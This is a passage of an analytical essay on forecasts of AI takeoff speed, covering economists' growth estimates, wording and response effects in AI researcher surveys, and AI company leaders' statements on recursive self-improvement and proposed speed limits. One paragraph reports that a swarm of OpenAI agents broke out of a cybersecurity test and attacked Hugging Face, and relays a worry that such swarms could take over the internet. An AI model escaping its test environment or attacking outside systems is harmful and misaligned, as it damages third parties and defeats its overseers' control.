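Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, expects AI to add much less than the typical economist does. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimates the productivity gain by multiplying the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. In a 2024 article for Fortune, he put the share at 4.6% of US tasks over ten years, because he excluded most physical work and jobs that depend on social contact. His estimate for productivity growth, about 0.07 percentage points a year, implies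 an average saving of roughly 15%:

$$0.046 \times 0.15 \approx 0.007$$

or 0.7% over the decade.

The result depends heavily on these inputs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula and estimated 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, at least seven times Acemoglu's estimate, according to the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*. Their exact figure depends on how widely companies adopt AI and how much work it can profitably do.

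Acemoglu has hardly changed his forecast. *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in June 2026 he still expected a gain of about 0.55% over ten years. He also said that huge productivity gains from automation would need something close to AGI, which he doubted would arrive soon. By October, in a discussion collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), he had no doubt that AI models were impressive, but thought companies might be creating "distorted intelligence rather than superintelligence".

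His 0.55% estimate is therefore a poor argument against a fast takeoff. It applies to an economy in which AI affects about one task in twenty, which is far short of AGI. Anyone who uses it to show that AGI would have little effect is assuming that AGI won't arrive.

### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus of Yale, another Nobel laureate, looked for early signs of an economic singularity, a point after which computing and AI sharply accelerate growth. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he argued that whether one occurs depends on how easily computers can replace other inputs, such as human labour. If a singularity were close, economic data should already show signs such as faster productivity growth and a rising share of income going to the owners of capital instead of to workers. Most of his tests were negative, and he concluded that a singularity wasn't near.

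Those data predate ChatGPT, but the tests remain useful because anyone can repeat them. They also show that a single sign of explosive growth isn't enough. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expected that if AI progress was rapid, workers' share of output would fall from 55% in 2025 to 45% by 2050, but they forecast growth of only 3.5%. AI could shift a great deal of income from workers to owners without causing explosive growth.

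### Korinek and explosive growth

Anton Korinek, an economist who studies advanced AI, takes the possibility of explosive growth more seriously. In a 2023 review of growth models, he and Philip Trammell considered what would happen if AI could do ordinary production and research. Today, adding machines brings diminishing returns because there are only so many people to work with them. If machines could do all the work, an economy could use its output to build more machines, which would produce still more output. Some machines would also do research, making the rest more productive. In some of the models, the growth rate itself keeps rising.

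This argument and Jones's differ mainly over whether AI and robots will be able to do all essential work. If they can, humans will no longer be the weak link, but energy, raw materials or slow experiments might become the new one. Full automation therefore makes explosive growth possible but doesn't guarantee it.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, September 2026) models three possible paths for the US economy to 2030. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, growth reaches 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

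*Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future* describes an earlier survey of leading growth economists, including Jones. They overwhelmingly expected world growth of around 2% a year over the coming century, and most put their 90% range between 1% and 4%. Jones explores much faster growth in the 2026 scenarios, but these are possibilities to compare, not forecasts, so they don't show that he expects it. The scenarios paper was published by the Anthropic Institute, part of an AI company, though its authors say the views are their own.

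### Do economists doubt the AI or the growth?

Most economists doubt that AI will greatly speed up economic growth. In Karger and colleagues' survey, those who explained why powerful AI might have modest effects most often said that businesses would take time to adopt it. They pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity noticeably. They also mentioned shortages of chips and energy, an ageing population, trade wars, and political unrest if many people lost their jobs.

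The economists Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas state this view especially clearly. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they say that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening and will continue. Yet they call growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and consider 4–5% a more reasonable expectation. They make no claim about 2080 or 2100. Moll is also one of the two people betting money against 15% growth by the end of 2033.

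Karger and colleagues tried to measure what economists disagree about. For growth in 2025–2029, disagreement over how AI would affect the economy accounted for 16% of the total variation in the forecasts, and disagreement over the likelihood of rapid AI progress for only 0.3%. Nearly all the rest came from individual economists' uncertainty.

That comparison partly reflects how small an effect most economists expect rapid AI progress to have on growth. Suppose one economist gives rapid progress a 7% chance and another gives it 20%, and both think it would add one percentage point to growth. Their growth forecasts should differ by only 0.13 points. If both thought it would add 30 points, their forecasts would differ by almost four points. Disagreement about AI progress may therefore matter much more among people who expect explosive growth.

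Some of the apparent disagreement about economics may also reflect different assumptions about AI. One economist might take "rapid progress" to mean AI that only just meets the description, while another imagines superintelligence soon afterwards. Karger and colleagues think these differences had a limited effect, because participants' written explanations suggested they mostly understood the scenarios similarly.

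These forecasts are little help in predicting how long it will take to get from AGI to superintelligence. Moll and Imas's position is compatible with a very fast takeoff in AI's abilities and a slow one in economic output. Weak links could slow AI research too, but GDP growth forecasts don't show how much economists expect them to.

### What do economists see so far?

Economists disagree even about whether AI has already raised US productivity. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper based mostly on work completed in June, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge the overall effect to be small so far. They attribute the recent rise in productivity growth mainly to causes that predate the spread of generative AI. AI use is growing quickly, but most firms still use it little or not at all.

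Others read the data more optimistically. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas changed his mind in March 2026 and wrote that national statistics were showing signs of gains from AI. Stanford's Erik Brynjolfsson had also pointed to strong output growth while official job gains were revised down, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*. However, data centre spending could explain some of that growth, and Brynjolfsson co-founded an AI consulting firm.

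Economists who expect slow adoption would predict the small effects AI has today. These effects are weaker evidence against a later takeoff than for slow adoption, because AI could improve enormously before most firms reorganise their work around it.

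## How much do the answers depend on how the question is asked?

Small changes in wording can move experts' forecasts by decades. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task by 2047, but didn't give them the same chance of being able to do every occupation until 2116. Forecasts of takeoff speed are probably at least as sensitive to wording, because the questions are vaguer and few respondents have thought about them for long. Trends are more trustworthy than single dates, as long as the wording stays the same. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast dates for both tasks and occupations moved earlier.

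AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* has since reported results from 2024. The 2023 survey is still especially useful for studying wording because *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the individual answers.

### Tasks or occupations?

The 2047 date comes from 1,714 answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task. Another 774 answers were about "full automation of labor", which requires machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The two dates were 69 years apart in 2023, and more than 60 years apart in 2016 and 2022, even though occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every job. The team assigned the questions at random, so the gap is unlikely to come from differences between the people who answered.

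Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they describe several differences between the questions. Only people answering the task question were asked to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before giving a date for full automation, people answering about occupations estimated when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then named a job they thought would be among the last. Thinking about that job may have made full automation seem further away. (The most common choice was computing and mathematical work, so many of these AI researchers apparently expected jobs like their own to be among the last automated.) Some people may also have thought about physical work only when the question mentioned occupations.

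Another question offers a rough check. Respondents estimated how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it. Grace and colleagues report that projecting that pace forward gives a median of 19 more years, compared with 24 years for all tasks and 93 for all occupations. This slightly favours the earlier date, although reaching human level in one area is easier than reaching it in everything.

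The earlier date is also much better known. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the survey and found that six gave only the date for tasks, one gave both dates, and none gave only the date for occupations. He recommends pooling the two sets of answers, which gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Pooling keeps people from choosing whichever date they prefer, though the result isn't an exact answer to either question.

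The gap matters because the survey's takeoff questions start from HLMI. If respondents imagine HLMI as something less than the automation of every job, they are measuring takeoff from an earlier point. They may allow time for robots to improve before technological progress speeds up, and therefore give lower odds of a speed-up within two years of HLMI.

### A year or a probability?

Grace's team also asked about dates in two ways. Half the respondents gave the number of years until HLMI had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave its probability within 10, 20 and 40 years. Adamczewski lists the median answers:

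| Question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance of HLMI | 5 years |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 years |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 years |
| Chance of HLMI within 10 years | 10% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% |

The half of respondents who named a year put a 50% chance 20 years away, while the half who named a probability gave only a 30% chance at 20 years and didn't reach 50% until 40 years. When Grace and colleagues combined each half's answers into a single curve, the first group reached 50% after 17 years and the second after 34.

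The same thing happened with single occupations. The median respondent who gave probabilities thought there was a 50% chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043. Among those who instead named the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% chose 2043 or earlier.

One possible reason is that asking people for the year when an event reaches a 90% chance may encourage them to assume it will happen, because they have to give a year or write something like "never". People asked for the chance that it happens within ten years can write 0%. Grace and colleagues don't know which method is more accurate, so they give both equal weight.

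For takeoff, survey respondents only gave probabilities for fixed periods after HLMI. If the pattern for HLMI dates carries over, asking them how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance would have produced faster takeoff estimates. This might explain a little of the difference between the survey and Metaculus, where forecasters estimate the wait directly. But Metaculus also has different forecasters and an easier starting point, so nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from how the question was asked.

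The format of a probability can matter even more. In an earlier study by Ezra Karger and others, members of the public estimated existential risks from AI. One group first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way.

Grace doubts that this undermines her own survey. She argues that someone who believes a risk is one in a million would probably enter 0% or 1%, not 5%, and she knows of only one study that has found the effect. Her reply is convincing for a takeoff estimate of 20%, but less so for very small probabilities, such as the estimates below 0.5% that superforecasters gave for extreme events in METR's pilot.

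### Who replies?

The 15% response rate in 2023 was normal for such a large survey, but the result could be misleading if the 85% who didn't respond hold different views.

To reduce this danger, Grace's team kept the invitation vague and offered everyone $50, which had substantially increased the response rate in a trial. They also looked up public information about 369 people who replied and 589 who didn't. People in industry replied at 61% of the overall rate, women at 66%, people with at least 1,000 citations at 69%, and people in Asia at 84%.

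Some of these differences probably matter little. Citation counts had no significant effect on forecasts of when HLMI would arrive. People who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than others did, so a higher response rate in Asia would have made the overall forecast slightly earlier. The shortage of people from industry may matter more for takeoff, since Field and colleagues found that researchers at frontier companies were more confident than academics about automating AI research. But most people in industry don't work at frontier companies. Grace and colleagues also compared these groups' views only on the arrival and consequences of HLMI, not on takeoff speed.

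In her October 2025 answers, Grace also addressed the suspicion that people worried about AI had inflated the survey's estimates of extinction risk. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median risk of 5%, the same as the whole group. Few people quit the survey partway through, and the median would still have been 5% even if the least worried 5% had quit and the least worried 5% of the rest had skipped the question.

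These are good answers about extinction risk, but they don't show that the takeoff estimates are equally robust. A calculation about people who dropped out also isn't much evidence about the far larger number who never started. Grace accepts that some bias is hard to eliminate and suggests paying some people much more than $50 to see whether the extra respondents answer differently.

### Dietterich's criticism

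Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some, respondents had to assume that HLMI would be built, which not every researcher accepts, and he thought people could use almost any answer to support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents were analysing the risks carefully, and noted that they didn't have to justify their predictions.

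Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, partly because the scenarios didn't make clear what the imagined AI could do or when it would exist. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face ignored her invitation, as she usually does when strangers email her requests for work. She suspected that the survey attracted junior people and people keen to be heard. Highly cited researchers did respond at a lower rate, which fits her suspicion about junior people.

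Grace told Scientific American that at least one survey should find out whether AI researchers consider existential risk a real concern. In 2025, she added that half the respondents had answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before seeing any mention of extinction. She estimated from a tiny informal poll that perhaps 10% of non-respondents had declined because of their opinions, and thought even that was unlikely. She agreed that the forecasts are only rough estimates, but governments have to act on some guess about the future, and she would rather they knew what informed people think.

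Dietterich's objection to assuming HLMI is weaker for questions about takeoff, because nobody can estimate what will happen after HLMI without assuming it arrives. The answers become misleading when people quote them without that assumption. The question about the intelligence explosion argument is easier to criticise, because respondents read a short case for an explosion and no case against it. This might make the idea seem more credible or make sceptics more suspicious. Grace's team could measure the effect by also showing half the respondents an objection, such as the time that experiments take.

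### What does an average hide?

Suppose ten experts estimate the chance of a fast takeoff. Six say 5% and four say 70%. The median is 5%, but the mean is

$$\frac{6 \times 5 + 4 \times 70}{10} = 31$$

or 31%. A report of the median would suggest that experts dismiss the idea, while a report of the mean would suggest that they consider it fairly likely. Neither would reveal that the experts have split into two camps. If two of the six changed their answer to 70%, the median would jump to 70%, but the mean would rise only to 44%.

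Another way to combine the answers is to convert each probability into odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) and take the geometric mean, which gives 19% in this example. This method gives more weight to very confident answers, but it fails when people answer 0% or 100%, as many did in the AI Impacts survey.

Real answers can be just as divided. Adamczewski found that when respondents were asked how likely machines were to be able to do every occupation by 2080 or 2100, many estimates were near 0% and many others were near 100%. Estimates for tasks were less polarised but still varied widely. When he pooled the answers to both versions, the middle half of estimates for full automation by 2048 ranged from 1% to 60%.

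Averaging years instead of probabilities also lets a few extreme answers distort the result. The median answer for when HLMI would have a 90% chance of being feasible was 50 years, but the mean was about 457,000 years, probably because a handful of people answered "never" or something similar, which Grace's team recorded as 100 million years. The team avoids this problem by averaging the probabilities for each year.

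Readers may also mistake the narrow shaded band around the combined forecast on the survey's charts for the spread of individual forecasts. The band shows how precisely the survey measured the average. A band containing 95% of individual forecasts would cover almost the whole chart.

### Why is takeoff especially hard to ask about?

Respondents can interpret the threshold for a "dramatic" increase differently, because the technology question gives a factor of ten as an example, not as a minimum. If two people both expect research to go four times faster but only one considers that dramatic, they would give very different probabilities.

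They can also picture the condition differently. Suppose two researchers agree that a fast takeoff has a 40% chance if HLMI arrives before 2040, when companies are spending heavily on computing power, and a 10% chance if it arrives later. One gives early arrival an 80% chance, and the other gives it 20%. Their answers should be

$$0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.34$$

$$0.2 \times 0.4 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.16$$

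or 34% and 16%. They seem to disagree about takeoff, but they disagree only about timelines. Asking for separate estimates for early and late arrival would reveal this.

Many takeoff questions may never have an agreed answer. Nobody can score a forecast that assumes HLMI if HLMI doesn't arrive. Even if it does, people may disagree about the date, and without a start date nobody can score a forecast about the two years after it arrives. Forecasters therefore get little feedback that could improve their judgement.

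Finally, few respondents have thought much about the subject. In the 2023 survey, only 7.6% said they had thought a great deal about when human-level AI would arrive. Grace and colleagues estimated that the whole survey took a median of 16 minutes, which left little time for a difficult question about takeoff. Even on the simpler questions about dates, 206 of 2,752 respondents gave at least one impossible answer, in which an event was less likely to have happened by a later year than by an earlier one. Grace and colleagues excluded those answers, but they can't detect careless answers that are possible.

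### Which remedies help, and what do they cost?

Better questions would settle only part of the disagreement. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, people with similar training who work at the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

Precise thresholds, such as the threefold acceleration in METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), make it clearer what people disagree about. But questions that use them take effort to understand, and METR's pilot had only 18 participants.

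Written explanations help show whether people understood a question in the same way. They also address Dietterich's complaint that nobody had to justify a prediction. But they take time, so in practice organisers have to choose between many quick answers and a few careful ones. Karger and colleagues paid economists about $800 each for their eight-hour survey. Paying all 2,778 AI Impacts respondents that much would cost about $2.2 million, compared with about $140,000 at $50 each.

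An easier method is to test the questions in advance. Grace's team asks trial respondents to think aloud as they answer, which can expose confusing wording but can't make up for what respondents don't know. The team also keeps the wording almost identical from year to year so that the results remain comparable, but this can preserve mistakes. For example, the HLMI question uses 40 years, while the other date questions use 50, because of an error in an earlier survey.

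Repeated panels, such as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, can track how panelists change their minds, but panelists may drop out or become less typical of their profession as they practise forecasting. News can also arrive while a survey is open. In spring 2026, METR updated its time-horizon results three days before the panel's survey closed, so early and late respondents had different information about the measure they were forecasting. Forecasting Research Institute staff still had to summarise each group with a single median.

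Organisers can also reward people for predicting other participants' answers. This lets them pay for accuracy within weeks, even if the event is decades away. But someone with good evidence for an unpopular view earns most by predicting that others will disagree with her. Readers can also mistake her prediction for her own view, as they did with the panel's 2030 scenarios.

Organisers can score forecasts of near-term indicators without a long wait. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which people forecast a single year of progress. About half of the survey covered benchmarks related to AI research and development, and much of the rest covered effects such as cyberattacks and company revenue. However, someone may predict benchmark scores well and still be wrong about what happens after AGI. Leading benchmarks also often reach their maximum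 scores within two years of release, after which they can no longer measure progress.

The most relevant indicator would be how much AI is speeding up AI research. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends that the leading companies measure this in a standard way, since outsiders can only infer it from indirect signs. But each company has a reason to keep the figures from its competitors, so forecasters may not get to see them.

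## What have the leaders of AI companies said about takeoff speed?

Leaders of the biggest AI companies increasingly talk about a fast takeoff, and by late 2026 two of them wanted limits on how fast it could go. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in February 2026 that takeoff would be faster than he had originally thought. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that AI was already advancing "drastically faster" because it was helping to build its successors. Few of the leaders' statements contain a number that can be checked, and many are about dates rather than speed. Leaders know things that outsiders don't, but they also have a lot to gain if people believe them.

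### Sam Altman

Altman set out his early view in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), three weeks before the release of GPT-4. He wanted a gradual transition, so that people and institutions would have time to understand what was happening and adapt. He was discussing takeoff speed in the classic sense, and thought takeoff could be slow or fast. He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was an early AGI followed by a slow takeoff. Although he preferred a gradual transition, he expected even one that started slowly to go "pretty quickly in the final stages".

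Sam Altman preferred an early AGI partly to avoid a "compute overhang." If AGI came late, the world would have far more computing power by then, and the new AI could immediately use it to run more copies of itself or train a successor. The argument was convenient for OpenAI, which wanted to build AGI soon. Critics pointed out that Altman later tried to raise money for chip manufacturing, which would add to the computing power available for a fast takeoff.

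In a January 2025 question-and-answer session on Reddit, Altman called a fast takeoff "more plausible than I thought a couple of years ago", according to Maginative's *Key Takeaways from OpenAI's Reddit AMA*. He gave no probability, so it is unclear how likely he considered a fast takeoff or how much his view had changed.

In June 2025, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started". He was using "takeoff" more loosely than before, since nobody had built AGI as most people define it. He meant that scientists were already using AI to build better AI, which he called a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". He also raised the possibility of AI doing a decade of research in a year or a month, which would be 10 or 120 times the normal pace, but he didn't say how likely this was.

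In the same essay, Altman also reassured readers that he expected the singularity to happen "bit by bit", and he described technological progress as exponential and "one smooth curve". In Ord's model, growth is exponential when *r* is 1 and the doublings don't get faster. On that reading, Altman was announcing a takeoff but not predicting an intelligence explosion.

Altman made his clearest forecast in New Delhi in February 2026, when he said "It's going to be a faster takeoff than I originally thought" and called this stressful, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"*. He explained that OpenAI's internal models were speeding up its research. During the same visit, he said that society's inertia would make social change slower than some others in the industry expected, as NE Herald's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman says AI will reshape jobs* reports.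 This is consistent with his takeoff forecast, which was about AI's abilities rather than their effects on society.

In a podcast released on 6 December 2026, Altman said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", according to *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026). He was much less definite about speed, saying it was hard to have an intuition for how quickly models much smarter than people could do things. He wondered whether to think of "a thousand years or a hundred years or something else", apparently meaning years' worth of progress, and wouldn't make a confident prediction even about 2029.

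Altman also thought GDP might fall while people's lives improved enormously, because AI would make many things cheaper. Official growth figures adjust for falling prices, but imperfectly. If he is right, someone who correctly predicts a fast takeoff in technology could still be wrong to predict faster economic growth.

In the same interview, Altman said he wasn't very confident that a company could start full recursive self-improvement without something going wrong for people. He wanted limits on "how fast and how far" it could go. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes these as common limits that AI companies would agree on. Altman said this was hard for him to accept as a "natural-born tech accelerationist", though his 2023 essay had already suggested that AGI projects might need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments. He still wants a slow takeoff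 but no longer expects one to happen without limits.

### Dario Amodei

Amodei's best-known statement about speed comes from his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicted that powerful AI would allow biology and medicine to make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, and called the result the "compressed 21st century". This is a forecast of technological progress at roughly ten times the normal rate. He rejected the idea that AI would transform the world within days, because experiments take time and physical processes can only go so fast.

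The forecast is conditional on "powerful AI", which Amodei described in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) as able to work on its own for days or weeks with more skill than the most capable people in the world. That is close to what others call superintelligence. On Bostrom's definition, most of the takeoff would be over before Amodei's 5 to 10 years began, so the compressed century is little evidence of how long it takes to get from AGI to superintelligence.

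Amodei came closer to addressing the feedback loop in his January essay, where he wrote that AI might be only one or two years from autonomously building the next generation of AI. This estimate covers when the loop might close but not how fast AI would improve afterwards. He also wrote that AI's abilities had been rising smoothly while the public swung between excitement and disappointment.

By September, Amodei no longer thought the rise was smooth. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster "since roughly this summer", mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He didn't say how much faster, so it's unclear whether he meant something like METR's threefold acceleration or a much smaller change.

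In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. Whether this happens depends on how quickly AI's abilities grow, but also on how well companies prevent such behaviour and how well everyone else defends their systems.

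These two developments persuaded Amodei that companies should slow down. In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause, because researchers could not learn much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones they had then. He compared this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he thought researchers could learn a great deal from the models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He now wanted a slower takeoff, though he expected progress to "still seem fast" even if companies achieved it.

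In late November, Amodei turned this goal into proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He still considered stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, but wanted laws to include speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement. One such limit is a waiting period before a company may use a new model to develop its successors. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), he recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted only 14. The company also delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks.

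Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that a takeoff lasts for six more generations of Anthropic's models. Fourteen days for each would add up to

$$6 \times 14 = 84$$

days, or twelve weeks. Even that is probably too high, because the company could carry on its research with older models while it waited. With 60 to 90 days for each generation, the total would be 12 to 18 months, which is about as much time as Amodei said he wanted. His own figures therefore support the longer wait much better than the one Anthropic chose.

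### Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu, Zuckerberg and Musk

Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, told the Guardian in August 2025 that AI's impact would be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution's, and maybe ten times faster. He was forecasting the pace of change in society as a whole. If the Industrial Revolution took about a century, a change ten times faster would take about a decade, which is close to Amodei's compressed century. In September 2026, Hassabis agreed with Amodei's call to slow down, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026).

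Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now leads Google DeepMind, thinks AI progress is already accelerating. In an interview published on 29 November 2026, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant that AI helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is far short of AI doing all of that work itself.

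Kavukcuoglu's remark describes the recent past, and it also does not quantify any speedup. It is hard to reconcile with Google's finding in October that its AI progress had not significantly sped up. One possible explanation is that he was partly talking about competition, since a lab can catch up with its rivals without the whole field moving faster. Faridi (2026), in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports that he credited recursive self-improvement with improving the lab's position among its rivals.

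In July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, wrote that Meta's AI systems had begun to improve themselves, and that the improvement was slow for now but undeniable. He also said that superintelligence was "in sight". Meta was spending billions of dollars trying to build it.

Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, mostly talks about dates. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that in late 2024 he predicted AI smarter than any single person by the end of 2025, and that he was "100%" sure AI would be smarter than all of humanity combined by 2030. Musk presumably expected a takeoff shorter than the five years between these dates, because 2030 was the year by which he felt certain, and the year he thought most likely was probably earlier.

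### What do the leaders know?

The best reason to listen to these leaders is that they see AI systems before anyone else does and know how much their own researchers use them. Altman based his February forecast on OpenAI's internal work. *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the views of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who also cites internal results and expects recursive self-improvement within a few years.

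OpenAI says that its AI agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers ship eight times as much code as they did in 2021–2025. Both figures measure work, and more work doesn't speed up progress by the same amount. The company researchers Forethought interviewed expected progress to speed up far less than labour increased.

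Inside knowledge also helps company leaders more in predicting what AI will be able to do next year than in predicting the length of takeoff. They may have already seen next year's models. But the length of takeoff depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find, and on how long experiments take once AI is doing most of the research. No company has reached that stage, so company leaders have to guess too. They also have no obvious advantage over outsiders in predicting how quickly hospitals, factories or governments will change.

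### What do they gain?

The most obvious benefit of predicting a fast takeoff is financial. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that while Amodei was calling for a slowdown, Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. It was also boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion, roughly the annual output of the United States. That figure makes sense only to investors who believe AI will soon do a large share of the world's work. When Altman said in 2025 that a fast takeoff had become more plausible, the report reposted in Kowatek's *Sam Altman* (2025) called him "notorious for overpromising" and said he had recently lowered OpenAI's bar for AGI.

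Warnings can be useful to a company too. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's hires joined because of its reputation for responsible practices. Trent thinks Amodei's call for a slowdown "functions like a moat" that would protect the leading companies from competitors. Quartz more mildly described *The Adolescence of Technology* as a "positioning statement" as well as a warning.

These incentives don't all favour predictions of a fast takeoff. A company wants investors to expect enormous change, but it also wants voters and politicians to believe the change will be manageable. *The Gentle Singularity* suits both audiences, since it says that takeoff has begun and that living through it will be fine. We would expect Altman to write roughly this whether he believed it or only wanted to please people, so the essay is weak evidence either way.

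A third possibility is that leaders are sincere but their surroundings have made them overconfident. In *Where I stand on RSI*, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) argues that the competitive culture of San Francisco's AI companies amplifies every worry about AI, and that people who were already anxious became more so when they saw thousands of agents doing useful work around them. He points out that many of the dangers people warned about in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive when predicted. If Lambert is right, agreement among leaders is weaker evidence than it seems, because they work in the same small community and hear the same arguments.

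### Does asking for a slowdown make them more believable?

Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Musk all supported a slowdown in September 2026. Pachocki also hoped for one and, according to Mowshowitz, said that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary. Statements that could cost the speaker money are usually more convincing, and a chief executive who only wanted to impress investors would have little reason to ask for limits on his own product.

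But leaders can support a future slowdown without giving anything up now. In a 2023 response to Altman's essay, Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compared OpenAI to an oil company that promises to deal with climate change someday while it keeps drilling. The comparison is less fair to Anthropic after November 2026, when the company accepted a delay of at least six weeks in a close race.

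Investors don't seem to have minded the delay much. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. One morning's share price is poor evidence, because many things can move it. Investors may also have thought that the delay made new laws less likely, or that a company worried about its own technology must have something valuable. Still, if a promise to slow down doesn't hurt the company, it is weak evidence of how strongly its leader believes in the danger.

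Most of the proposals would also apply to competitors. A leader who expects a fast and dangerous takeoff would want such rules, since slowing down alone would let a rival get there first. A leader who wants to protect an existing lead would want them too. A better test of what leaders believe would be whether a company keeps its limits when a competitor ignores them and overtakes it, which hasn't happened yet.

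### How far are they from other experts?

Gizmodo contrasted the leaders' predictions with those of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel and reported that experts gave "rapid progress" by 2030 only a 23% chance. The 23% figure repeats the mistake in the panel's original report, so it can't be read as a probability.

There seems to be a gap, but it is mainly about timelines. The leaders Gizmodo quotes predicted when AI would match or surpass people, and the panel's question also had a fixed date, so neither was a forecast of takeoff speed. Two experts quoted in the article gave reasons to expect slower change, such as bottlenecks that would become visible only once AI had sped up everything around them. Amodei and Altman accept part of this argument, as their remarks about slow experiments and social inertia show.

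Company leaders don't all agree. Gizmodo reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, called the pursuit of superintelligence absurd, and that Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce described the excitement about AGI as "hypnosis". Both companies sell AI products, so a commercial interest in AI doesn't by itself make a leader predict superintelligence. The average expert isn't a safe standard for judging the leaders who do predict it. When Todd scored recent forecasts of AI progress, he found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic and experts too cautious.

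## How did expectations change between GPT-4 and the reasoning models, 2023 to 2025?

Between 2023 and 2025, many forecasters came to expect AGI much sooner, but forecasts of takeoff speed changed less and in no clear direction. In January 2023, Tom Davidson thought AGI would probably lead to superintelligence in under a year. By the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project, best known for its scenario of a very fast takeoff, had become somewhat less confident of one and had moved its AGI dates later. The usual explanation for a fast takeoff also shifted, from AI making a sudden jump to AI gradually taking over AI research.

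### Yudkowsky and Christiano before GPT-4

Paul Christiano made the best-known case for a "slow" takeoff in a 2018 essay. He expected world output to double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. He argued that people usually build a worse version of something before they build a very good one. In his view, an AI slightly worse than a superintelligence would already transform the economy, so superintelligence would arrive in a world that was already changing very fast.

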